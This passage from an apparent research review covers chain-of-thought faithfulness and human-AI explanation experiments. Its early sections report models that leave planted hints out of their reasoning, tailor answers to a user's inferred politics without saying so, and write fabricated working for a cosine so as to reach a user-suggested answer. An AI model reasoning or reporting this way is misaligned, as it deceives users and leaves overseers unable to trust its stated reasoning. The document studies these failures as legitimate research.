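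Young also compared the chains with the final answers, which may be all that a user sees. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains referred to the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. I think it is at least as likely that the answers left out the hint because they were brief, since the prompt only asked the model to select an option.

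Real assistants also pick up information from emails, documents and web pages. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They asked for advice on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's political or ethical outlook. When an answer matched this outlook, they checked whether the chain of thought included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to it.

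All 15 models stated this less often when the evidence came through a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the outlook from raw emails or browsing history than when they received a summary.

Some of these answers may have matched the user's outlook by coincidence, leaving no tailoring to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding questions on which the model took a firm side without any evidence about the user, but they could not eliminate it. If evidence from tools influences the answers less, that would explain part of the gap.

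Researchers have found inconsistent reasoning without planting anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, who asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave reasoning for each answer. At least one answer must be wrong, although an ordinary error could also produce this result.

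### How a model added 36 and 59

The hint test can show that a chain of thought left something out, but not what the model did instead. To find that out, researchers at Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of an answer with its internal computation. They asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

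The model's internals showed that it used a different method, which Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes. One pathway roughly estimated the sum as near 92. Another worked out the last digit, using a stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. If so, it would describe the method taught in school however it had calculated the answer.

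The mismatch would matter if the model made a mistake, such as answering 85. An engineer who believed the explanation would conclude that the model had failed to carry the 1, and would try to repair a step it had not used. A rough estimate of 88 instead of 92 would lead to the same error, because 85 is the closest number to 88 that ends in 5.

This comparison shows that a model can give a fluent and mathematically correct description of a method without having used it. It covers only one model and one simple kind of problem, so it cannot show how often this happens. Anthropic's method also captures only a fraction of the computation, and such tools are disputed, so someone could argue that the model carried the 1 in a part the researchers did not see. However, an intervention on a related task supports the researchers' account. When they replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with features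 for "9 plus 9", the last digit of the model's answer changed from 5 to 8.

The model gave this explanation after its answer, so it was not strictly a chain of thought, though Barez and colleagues include it in their evidence. If the model had written out the carrying before answering, it could have used the written digits to reach the answer, and the same explanation might have been accurate.

Anthropic's researchers found that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached an answer, even when the reasoning comes first. They asked a model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that a person had got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine directly. Its internal activity indicated that it divided 4 by 5 and then wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the working changed to fit them.

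On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model actually computed the square root of 64, whatever answer the researchers suggested. The same model can therefore write both faithful and unfaithful chains of reasoning, and a reader who cannot do the calculation may not be able to tell them apart.

### A survey of 1,000 papers

Barez and colleagues also wanted to know how many researchers rely on chains of thought as explanations. They searched arXiv, an online research archive, and collected the 1,000 most recent papers that had at least eight pages and used a term such as "chain-of-thought" in the abstract. The papers date from April 2024 to June 2025.

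A language model, GPT-4o, read excerpts from each paper and assigned it to one of five levels. Papers at the lowest level do not claim that the chain of thought explains the model. Those at the second level use words such as "interpretable" only in passing, and those at the third show the chain to people as an explanation but build nothing on it. At the top two levels, a method or a safety argument depends on the chain. The level depended on which of the paper's claims would become false if someone proved that chains do not reflect the model's computation.

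Barez and colleagues report that 21.7 per cent of the papers make central claims that depend on faithful reasoning. This total combines the 18.6 per cent that GPT-4o placed in the level for methods with the 3.1 per cent it placed in the level for safety and deployment. One such paper might use chains of thought to diagnose a model's errors.

A check by a human reader casts doubt on this figure. The reader classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two sets of labels were within one level of each other for 80 of them. But GPT-4o put 10 papers in the top two levels that the reader placed lower. If the 100 papers were typical, GPT-4o would have put about 22 in those levels, so the reader placed nearly half of those lower. The true share could then be closer to 12 per cent, unless GPT-4o also missed papers that belonged in the top two levels. Most of the disagreements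 involved papers that used chains in their methods without explicitly claiming that the chains explained the model.

The shares for sensitive fields are based on very few papers. They were 14 of 35 in medicine (40 per cent), 14 of 37 in autonomous robots (38 per cent) and 3 of 13 in law and finance (23 per cent). If these were random samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be roughly 25 to 56 per cent for medicine and 8 to 50 per cent for law and finance.

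The results also depend on how the papers were classified. In an earlier version of the paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), the overall share was similar, at 24.4 per cent, but the share for autonomous systems was 63 per cent (17 of 27 papers), and the figure for law came from one paper out of four. The survey is reasonable evidence that many researchers treated chains of thought as explanations, but it cannot show that this was more common in work on tools for doctors or lawyers than in other work.

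### Incomplete but still useful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short account of a complex calculation has to omit something, and a chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly.

Researchers took chains of reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain must have contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many of the settings tested, and in up to 60 per cent for one small model.

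They also generated many chains for the same question, expecting some to mention a hint that others left out. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 50 per cent. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern.

The 90 per cent figure is less reassuring for someone who reads a single chain, because it counts a mention in any of 16 attempts. If each attempt has the same chance p of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, which reaches 90 per cent when p is only about 13 per cent.

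Their best evidence comes from separating two ways in which a hint can affect an answer. It can act on the answer directly, or it can change the chain, which then changes the answer. To measure the second effect, Zaman and Srivastava removed the hint from the question but kept the chain that the model had written with the hint present:

effect through the chain = P(hinted answer, given the plain question and the hinted chain) − P(hinted answer, given the plain question and the plain chain)

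If the probability rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the chain has carried 30 percentage points of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions. The chains therefore helped determine the models' answers, rather than only justifying them afterwards.

This is a good reply to the claim that chains have nothing to do with answers, but it does not make chains adequate disclosures. Suppose an applicant's district leads a lender's model to write about unstable employment, and that text leads it to refuse the loan. The chain caused the refusal, but the applicant or a court would not learn from it that the district had mattered. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains are faithful, and they acknowledge that the automatic judge they used to detect mentions of hints was often wrong.

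A different defence, in METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a full explanation. On this view, the chain should be most informative when a model cannot do the task without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to work out.

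METR counted a chain of thought as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three chains that plausibly failed this standard. The standard is lenient, however. In METR's example, a model that falsely claimed to have seen "8 times 2" in a dream, and then added 7 to reach the clue's answer, would pass because it shows the steps.

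Another model then read the chains without seeing the clues and tried to identify the answers that had come from a clue. It identified 99.3 per cent of them, and did nearly as well with simple clues that were often missing from the chains. So a chain can reveal that something is wrong even when the reason in it is false or incomplete. However, METR's prompts pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often than usual.

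Detection is also harder when the behaviour is rare. The detector wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the runs without a clue. If a model used a clue in 10 of every 1,000 runs, the detector would catch about 10 of them and wrongly flag about 38 others. That may be acceptable if a person can examine all 48, but a flag alone would be poor evidence that the model had used a clue.

A chain of thought can also be useful as an argument, whether or not it describes what the model did. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the justification against the patient's symptoms and decide whether it supports the diagnosis. But the doctor would not learn that the model had relied on similarities to earlier patients, which could fail with the next patient even if the written reasoning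 looked just as good.

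## Experiments on whether transparency helps people catch a model's errors

An incomplete explanation could still protect patients if it helped the doctor notice when the model was wrong. Researchers test this by giving two groups the same advice from a model, showing only one group how the model works, and comparing their decisions. They look for over-reliance, which means following wrong advice. They also count how often people accept correct advice, because someone who rejected all advice would never over-rely on the model but would gain nothing from it.

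### Apartment prices and a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The participants were members of the public in the United States who did small paid tasks online. In the first experiment, they saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. The simpler of two models used only two of these facts:

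price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other model used all eight. Half of the participants who had a model could see its formula, and the other half saw only its predictions. With one simple model and one complex model, this made four groups. A fifth group had no model. The two models' predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for every apartment but one, so differences between the first four groups came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

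Participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the simple formula were much better than the other three groups at guessing the model's predictions. Based on the paper's test statistics, their advantage was about 0.9 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread among participants). People who saw the eight-part formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula.

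Knowing what the model would predict did not help people decide when to follow it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple formula stayed about as close to the model's predictions as people whose model was complex and hidden. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. Both groups would have done better to stay closer to the predictions, because the model was more accurate than they were on average.

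The twelfth apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so both models priced this small apartment far too high, at about $1.5 million. People who could see a formula stayed about $37,000 closer to that price than people who could not, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations.

The eleventh apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the models predicted prices of $1.1 million and $1.2 million. People who could see a formula made worse estimates of its price, though the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction.

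Having a model affected people's accuracy more than seeing its formula did. People with a model were more accurate than people without one by about 1.1 standard deviations on ordinary apartments, but less accurate by about 0.6 on the eleventh apartment. Seeing the formula made people worse at catching the model's mistake.

### Why a visible formula can hide a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with prices cut to a tenth, in case New York's prices had confused people, and got much the same result. They changed the procedure in two further experiments. The table gives the results for the apartment with three bathrooms, which appeared in all four experiments.

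| Experiment | How much less people corrected the model when its formula was visible (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| New York prices | 0.19 |
| Prices cut to a tenth | 0.34 |
| People estimated every price before hearing about the model | 0.01 |
| No estimate first, no warning | 0.37 |
| No estimate first, but a warning about the unusual layout | 0.00 |

In the third experiment, participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The disadvantage of a visible formula disappeared, perhaps because people had already noticed the odd layout.

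The researchers also measured how far people moved their estimates towards the advice. Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway. People moved about as far with the simple visible formula as with the hidden complex model. Labelling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

The third experiment does not prove that estimating first solved the problem, because it also dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. That step may have influenced the earlier results. People who knew the formula could guess its inflated price correctly, and may then have stuck too close to that guess. People without the formula often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower price, which gave them a better starting point for their own estimate.

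The fourth experiment separated these possibilities. Participants did not guess the model's prediction or estimate a price in advance, yet those who saw the formula still corrected the model less. Half of the participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With this message, seeing the formula no longer made a difference for the apartment in the table. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the difference fell from 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

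Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the problem to information overload. In their explanation, people busy with a formula's numbers pay less attention to the apartment, and a warning directs their attention back to it. The poor results with the eight-part formula on ordinary apartments also fit this explanation.

However, the researchers found no strong effect of using the eight-part formula instead of the two-part one on people's ability to spot mistakes, which suggests that the quantity of information isn't the whole problem. A formula may also make a bad price look reasonable. Someone who sees that each bathroom is worth $350,000 has an apparent reason to expect an apartment with three to be expensive. The warning could have worked by making people doubt that reason.

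The researchers could easily see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments accordingly. But they were looking for a flaw, whereas the participants had to value one apartment after another. An auditor may therefore benefit from seeing a model even if the people who use it every day do not.

### Clinicians and a biased model

The US Food and Drug Administration has called for medical AI to make its logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review the reasoning behind its advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a review protects patients. The online study recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

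Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease). A patient could have more than one of these. The clinicians judged two patients without AI and then six with a model's advice. The advice came from a standard model for three of those six, and from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to also see explanations, which were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

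One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps revealed the fault by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Their accuracy with AI was as follows:

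| | Advice only | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding heatmaps raised it by about 2 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the heatmaps' effect runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible. But even a gain of 7.2 points would leave the clinicians less accurate than they had been on their own.

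The Hospitalist reports that most of the harm came from a loss of specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. They could have avoided this by ignoring the model, and a heatmap centred on bones was a good reason to do so. Jabbour said that the team had expected the clinicians to notice this.

These heatmaps accurately showed that the model was using the wrong evidence, unlike some saliency maps studied by Adebayo and colleagues, which looked the same whatever the network had learned. Many clinicians still did not act on what the heatmaps showed, and part of the reason may be that they did not know what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7 per cent of the clinicians were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and that only 31.6 per cent had used decision-support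 tools before. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers also suggested that clinicians might need training with such explanations, or that a written description might work better than an image.

A sentence such as "this model is responding to the patient's age" would be harder to miss. But someone would first have to work out that the highlighted bones indicated age, and a developer who knew that would do better to fix the model than to add written explanations of its mistakes.

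### Used cars and advice that is usually right

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars' asking prices were reasonable or too high. The participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers. Each person saw 16 listings, with photographs, specifications and advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right for 75 per cent of them, judged against the opinions of three car experts.

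Half the participants also received a short written explanation of the advice. They followed correct advice 74.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.9 per cent for the others. They rejected wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time, compared with 40.0 per cent for the others, a difference well within chance. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

Mishra and colleagues warn that this does not show that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. People who follow a mostly accurate adviser more often will make more correct decisions even if they do so indiscriminately. Suppose an explanation makes people follow all advice k percentage points more often, and the advice is right with probability a. In a choice between two options, accuracy then changes by

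k × a − k × (1 − a) = k(2a − 1)

With k = 5 and advice that is right 75 per cent of the time, accuracy rises by 2.5 points, close to the gain in the experiment. If the advice is right half the time, accuracy does not change, and if it is right 40 per cent of the time, accuracy falls by 1 point.

With explanations, people followed correct advice 4.7 percentage points more often and wrong advice 2.3 points more often, which is slightly better than following all advice more often regardless of quality. But the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and each participant saw only four listings with wrong advice. The results are roughly compatible with explanations lowering the rejection rate for wrong advice from 40 to 32 per cent, or raising it to 44. The experiment therefore does not show whether explanations made people better at telling correct advice from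 wrong.

The same experiment tested another form of transparency. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, using only the photographs, only the specifications, and then both. Half of the participants saw all three verdicts, and the others saw only the one based on both sources. People who saw all three followed correct advice more often, but they rejected wrong advice less often (35.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41.9 per cent for the others).

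This change occurred only when the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. Seeing the separate verdicts then reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent, but it made almost no difference when the verdicts conflicted. Agreement was not evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. People may have treated the verdicts as two independent opinions, although both came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

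Participants would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had accepted every piece of advice. Even the most accurate group, which saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations, was right 66.9 per cent of the time. An organisation that wants the most correct decisions on average might therefore have people defer to the model. But the usual reason for keeping a person in charge is to catch the cases the model gets wrong, and explanations did not measurably improve people's decisions in those cases.

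### What reviews of many studies find

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between set options. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who decided alone, but only slightly better than people who received the advice without explanations. The second comparison covered 7,706 participants.

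The small gain may be an overestimate, since studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger improvements. Haag compared feature attributions, similar past examples, and statements of what would have changed the result, and found that the type of explanation made no significant difference on average.

An average near zero can hide studies in which explanations helped and others in which they did harm. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) looked for conditions that separate the two. It re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier review and noted whether participants were told the right answer after each decision. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave this feedback.

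They measured synergy, the performance of people with AI minus that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. By this demanding standard, even the most accurate group in the used-car experiment would have negative synergy, because its 66.9 per cent is less than the AI's 75. When people received explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.48 to −0.11. When they received both, it was +0.30, though the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, included zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

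A plausible reason is that explanations become useful once people learn which kinds go with mistakes. A clinician who repeatedly saw heatmaps centred on bones and then learned that the patients did not have pneumonia might soon stop trusting such advice. But the clinicians in the experiment saw only three cases with biased advice, and the used-car buyers never learned which of their decisions were correct.

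The evidence for this is still tentative. Only 24 of the 370 results in the analysis came from people who had both explanations and feedback. None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

### Explanations that people can check

An explanation of a model's reasoning is not necessarily evidence about the case. The triangle calculation supports the answer of 30 even if the model reached it another way. The heatmaps, by contrast, gave clinicians accurate information about the model but no new information about whether the patient had pneumonia. Mishra and colleagues draw on research by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who argue that explanations help mainly when people can use them to verify an answer.

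An explanation also has to tell people something they do not already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier studies with this in mind. In one, people tried to identify deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. People are very bad at detecting deception without help. In one dataset of hotel reviews, they identified the fake ones only 51.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent by guessing. In the other study, people judged whether a text expressed positive or negative sentiment, and explanations made little difference because they added almost nothing to what readers could see for themselves.

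*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied AI explanations in a trivia tournament. Twenty-three experienced players formed teams and chose AI systems to assist them. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and decided whether to change their own. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12 per cent more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

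Players could check such an explanation by asking whether the clue fitted the proposed answer. But the researchers did not assign explanations at random, and an AI system that cites clues may also be better at answering, so the citations may not account for all of the benefit. Coherent reasoning was a sign that an AI answer was correct, but players put more trust in superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations.

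In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI system's predictions made more accurate decisions than the system. The share was similar among people who also saw neutral explanations, but lower in two groups whose explanations the researchers had adjusted for persuasiveness. This finding was exploratory, but it gives developers no reason to expect more persuasive explanations to help people catch mistakes.

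### Making people think first

The trivia players and the participants in the third apartment experiment had to answer before they saw any advice. This is an example of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think about a case before they can accept a model's answer. Mishra and colleagues report that earlier work found such designs reduced over-reliance but required more effort.

Another problem in the trivia results is that people may defend an answer too strongly once they have committed to it. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion in 1.7 per cent of cases, but they failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9 per cent. The problem was worst when one AI system made the same mistake as the team. Teams then failed to switch to a correct suggestion 64.5 per cent of the time, and the most skilled teams were especially prone to this.

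A design that makes people think first can make them less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject right advice. Which error is worse depends on the task and on how often the model is right. A clinician who is right 73 per cent of the time alone and 62 per cent with a biased model would benefit from being more reluctant to follow it. The same reluctance would probably harm a used-car buyer if the model is more accurate than the buyer.

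A warning about unusual cases, like the one in the fourth apartment experiment, avoids some of this burden because it makes people think harder only when there is a reason to. But the researchers knew which apartments were unusual and placed the warnings by hand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect such cases. That model would miss some unusual cases and flag some ordinary ones, and people might learn to ignore its warnings. It also wouldn't help people catch mistakes on cases that look ordinary.

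An organisation can also avoid the problem of persuasion by collecting human and AI judgments separately and combining them afterwards. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this approach with AI advice that came with explanations, and combining separate judgments was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. Among expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the advice did not improve accuracy, while combining independent judgments raised it by 3 percentage points. The approach did worse on the fake hotel reviews, where the human judgments were little better than guesses.

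### From online tasks to professional work

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who earned a few dollars for an unfamiliar task. They had little to lose from a wrong answer and no duty to a patient or customer. An online experiment can still show that a visible formula can distract people, because the researchers randomly assign who sees it and keep everything else the same. But the size of the effect, such as the $37,000 in the apartment experiment, may be quite different for an estate agent who has valued hundreds of homes and would notice a third bathroom immediately.

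Studies of professionals have also had mixed results, which makes it less likely that the disappointing results are due only to careless participants. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Five found that performance improved, six found no effect and two found that it got worse.

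*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both a prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. By contrast, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

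Expertise seems to help in some ways. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars were more likely to reject wrong advice. But the skilled trivia teams were more likely to stick with their own mistakes, so researchers cannot assume that professionals will do better than the public at every task.

Even the study of 457 clinicians was a web survey. The clinicians had no patient in the room and no colleague to consult, and half of the AI advice came from biased models. In a hospital, mistakes might be much rarer, and clinicians who had seen a model give good advice for months could be less alert when it failed. But they would also have more time to learn its weaknesses, and they would often find out later whether a diagnosis had been right.

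Not every profession gets that kind of feedback. A loan officer who follows a model's advice to lend will eventually learn whether the borrower repays, but one who follows its advice to refuse cannot learn whether the refusal was a mistake, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay or default. Even if the model explained the refusal, the officer would lack the feedback that was associated with better decisions in the studies Berger and colleagues re-analysed.

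## Experiments on whether transparency makes a model seem accurate and fair

People who cannot check a model's decisions have to rely on their impression of the model, which depends partly on what an organisation discloses. Researchers have tested whether seeing more information about a model makes people think better of it, even when the model is bad.

### A model that fails every Black man

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, deliberately built an unfair model. They used the records of 20,000 people who took the US bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers, between 1991 and 1997. The model predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. It ignores everything else in the records, including grades and class rank.

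The model is less accurate than a rule that predicts a pass for everybody, even though its accuracy of 93.7 per cent sounds good. The rule would be right 94.8 per cent of the time, because that is the share of candidates who passed.

The model and the rule disagree only about Black men. The model gains a correct answer for each Black man who failed and loses one for each who passed. It loses 11 overall, so among the 1,000 candidates

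Black men who passed − Black men who failed = 948 − 937 = 11

Suppose that 15 of the 1,000 candidates are Black men and 13 of them passed. The model would be right about only 2 of these 15 men (13 per cent), but right about 935 of the other 985 candidates (95 per cent). Because the group is so small, how the model treats it barely affects the overall accuracy.

Correll and colleagues recruited people online and randomly assigned them to see different amounts of information. The final sample was 83 people. All of them saw each candidate's profile, the model's decision, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. Twenty-eight people saw nothing else, 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy, and 28 saw those statistics, charts of the candidate's scores, and short profiles of three similar candidates with their real exam results. All the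 added information was true, but none of it showed how the model made its decisions.

Each person judged whether eight candidates would pass. Those who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the other two groups. Over-reliance, reported as a share of errors, was 89.3 per cent in the group that saw everything and 75.3 per cent in the others. People who saw everything gave the model a trust score of 25.3, compared with 16.8 from those who saw the least. The group in between gave it 20.1, which did not differ significantly from either.

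The results on fairness were weaker. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who saw the least rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9, while both other groups rated it at 4.8, a statistically significant difference. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of gender bias, overall bias or overall ethics, although the averages differed in the same direction.

In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people who saw the least raised a problem with race or gender. People in the other two groups did so less often and were less likely to say that important information was missing. Only three people in the whole experiment partly identified what the model relied on, and nobody identified it fully.

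### How true facts can mislead

Correll and colleagues took the term "trust junk" from earlier work by Emily Wall and colleagues. It refers to visual material that increases trust in a model but has no meaningful connection to the model or its data. They propose several ways their own trust junk might have increased trust.

One possible explanation is the sheer volume of information. Correll calls an overloaded display a "novocaine chart", after the dental anaesthetic, because it numbs viewers into accepting that they will not understand it. This fits the results fairly well, since agreement was highest among the people who saw the most information.

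The university's name and the label "AI system" may have made the model seem more authoritative, although it is a single rule about race and sex. All the participants saw both the name and the label, so the experiment can't show how much difference they made.

An accuracy figure can also impress people who do not know the base rate. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, a set of large randomised experiments from 2019, found that a model's stated accuracy affects how much people trust it. But in the bar exam study, adding accuracy statistics alone did not significantly increase trust.

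The researchers also chose what to show participants. They left out a measure of how much each characteristic affected the predictions because it would have immediately revealed the model's reliance on race and sex. For the three similar candidates, they showed the real exam results instead of the model's predictions. Otherwise, participants might have noticed that the model predicted every Black man would fail, including those who had passed.

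Finally, people may assume that a model uses every characteristic on display. A law student in the experiment criticised the model as unfair, arguing that admission test scores, grades and class rank are imperfect predictors of who will pass, but the model did not use any of them.

The added information included the real results of similar candidates, which are evidence about whether a candidate will pass. Since most candidates pass, this evidence would usually support the model's prediction, so part of the increase in agreement could come from sensible reasoning about the candidate. Such reasoning would not explain the higher ratings for racial fairness, which had already appeared in the group that saw only the accuracy statistics.

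Correll and colleagues added the information in bundles, so they cannot say which part had the most influence. They also didn't test a display that included the 94.8 per cent figure or the importance of race. The experiment is good evidence that true but irrelevant facts can make an unfair model more convincing, though relevant facts might have had the opposite effect.

### Whether charts are especially persuasive

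Charts may appeal to people much as photographs appealed to nineteenth-century scientists, by seeming to remove human judgment. Correll and colleagues cite Helen Kennedy and colleagues, who argue that the conventions of charts give an impression of objectivity and scientific fact. They also cite Evan Peck and colleagues, whose study in rural Pennsylvania found that people often trusted charts even from sources they considered biased in other contexts.

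The bar exam study cannot show whether charts alone have this effect, because the people who saw them also saw the profiles of similar candidates.

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that charts have a special effect on trust. Participants used a system that recommends which settings to try next, and the researchers explained its recommendations with rules, visuals or ordinary language. All three formats increased overall trust. Rules significantly increased five of the six components of the trust score, visuals three, and language one. If people trusted charts mainly for their appearance, visuals should have increased trust more than rules did.

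### Explanations with no content

The facts in the bar exam study contained information, but they were irrelevant to how the model decided. Researchers have also tested explanations that contain almost no information, which they call "placebic", after placebos in medicine.

The idea comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who asked people at a library's copying machine to let someone else go first. When the request was for only five pages, 60 per cent agreed without being given a reason, 94 per cent agreed when given the real reason that the person was in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". Langer and colleagues proposed that people consider a reason carefully only if something prompts them to.

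Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested how empty explanations affect trust, using a mock diet app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, for example that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third group read that the app used the details to calculate calories and nutritional values.

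Afterwards, 2 of the 10 people given no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 of the 10 given empty explanations and all 10 given real ones. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody without an explanation chose it, but 4 people in each of the other groups did.

The groups were very small, and all the participants had a background in information technology. The empty text also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, and that promise alone may have persuaded people to choose the salad.

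A larger experiment found that people may fail to distinguish empty explanations from useful ones. It did not find that they prefer an empty explanation to none. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to claim US Social Security, the state pension. Participants practised on ten cases and then did ten more without help. During practice, some saw empty explanations, such as that claiming at 70 would give this person the most benefits. Others were told why, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments.

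In the test, people who had received useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average. The error was 3.05 years with empty explanations and 2.87 with none. Yet people were about equally satisfied with the assistant whether its explanations were useful or empty. A company that evaluated its explanations only by customer satisfaction could therefore keep the empty ones.

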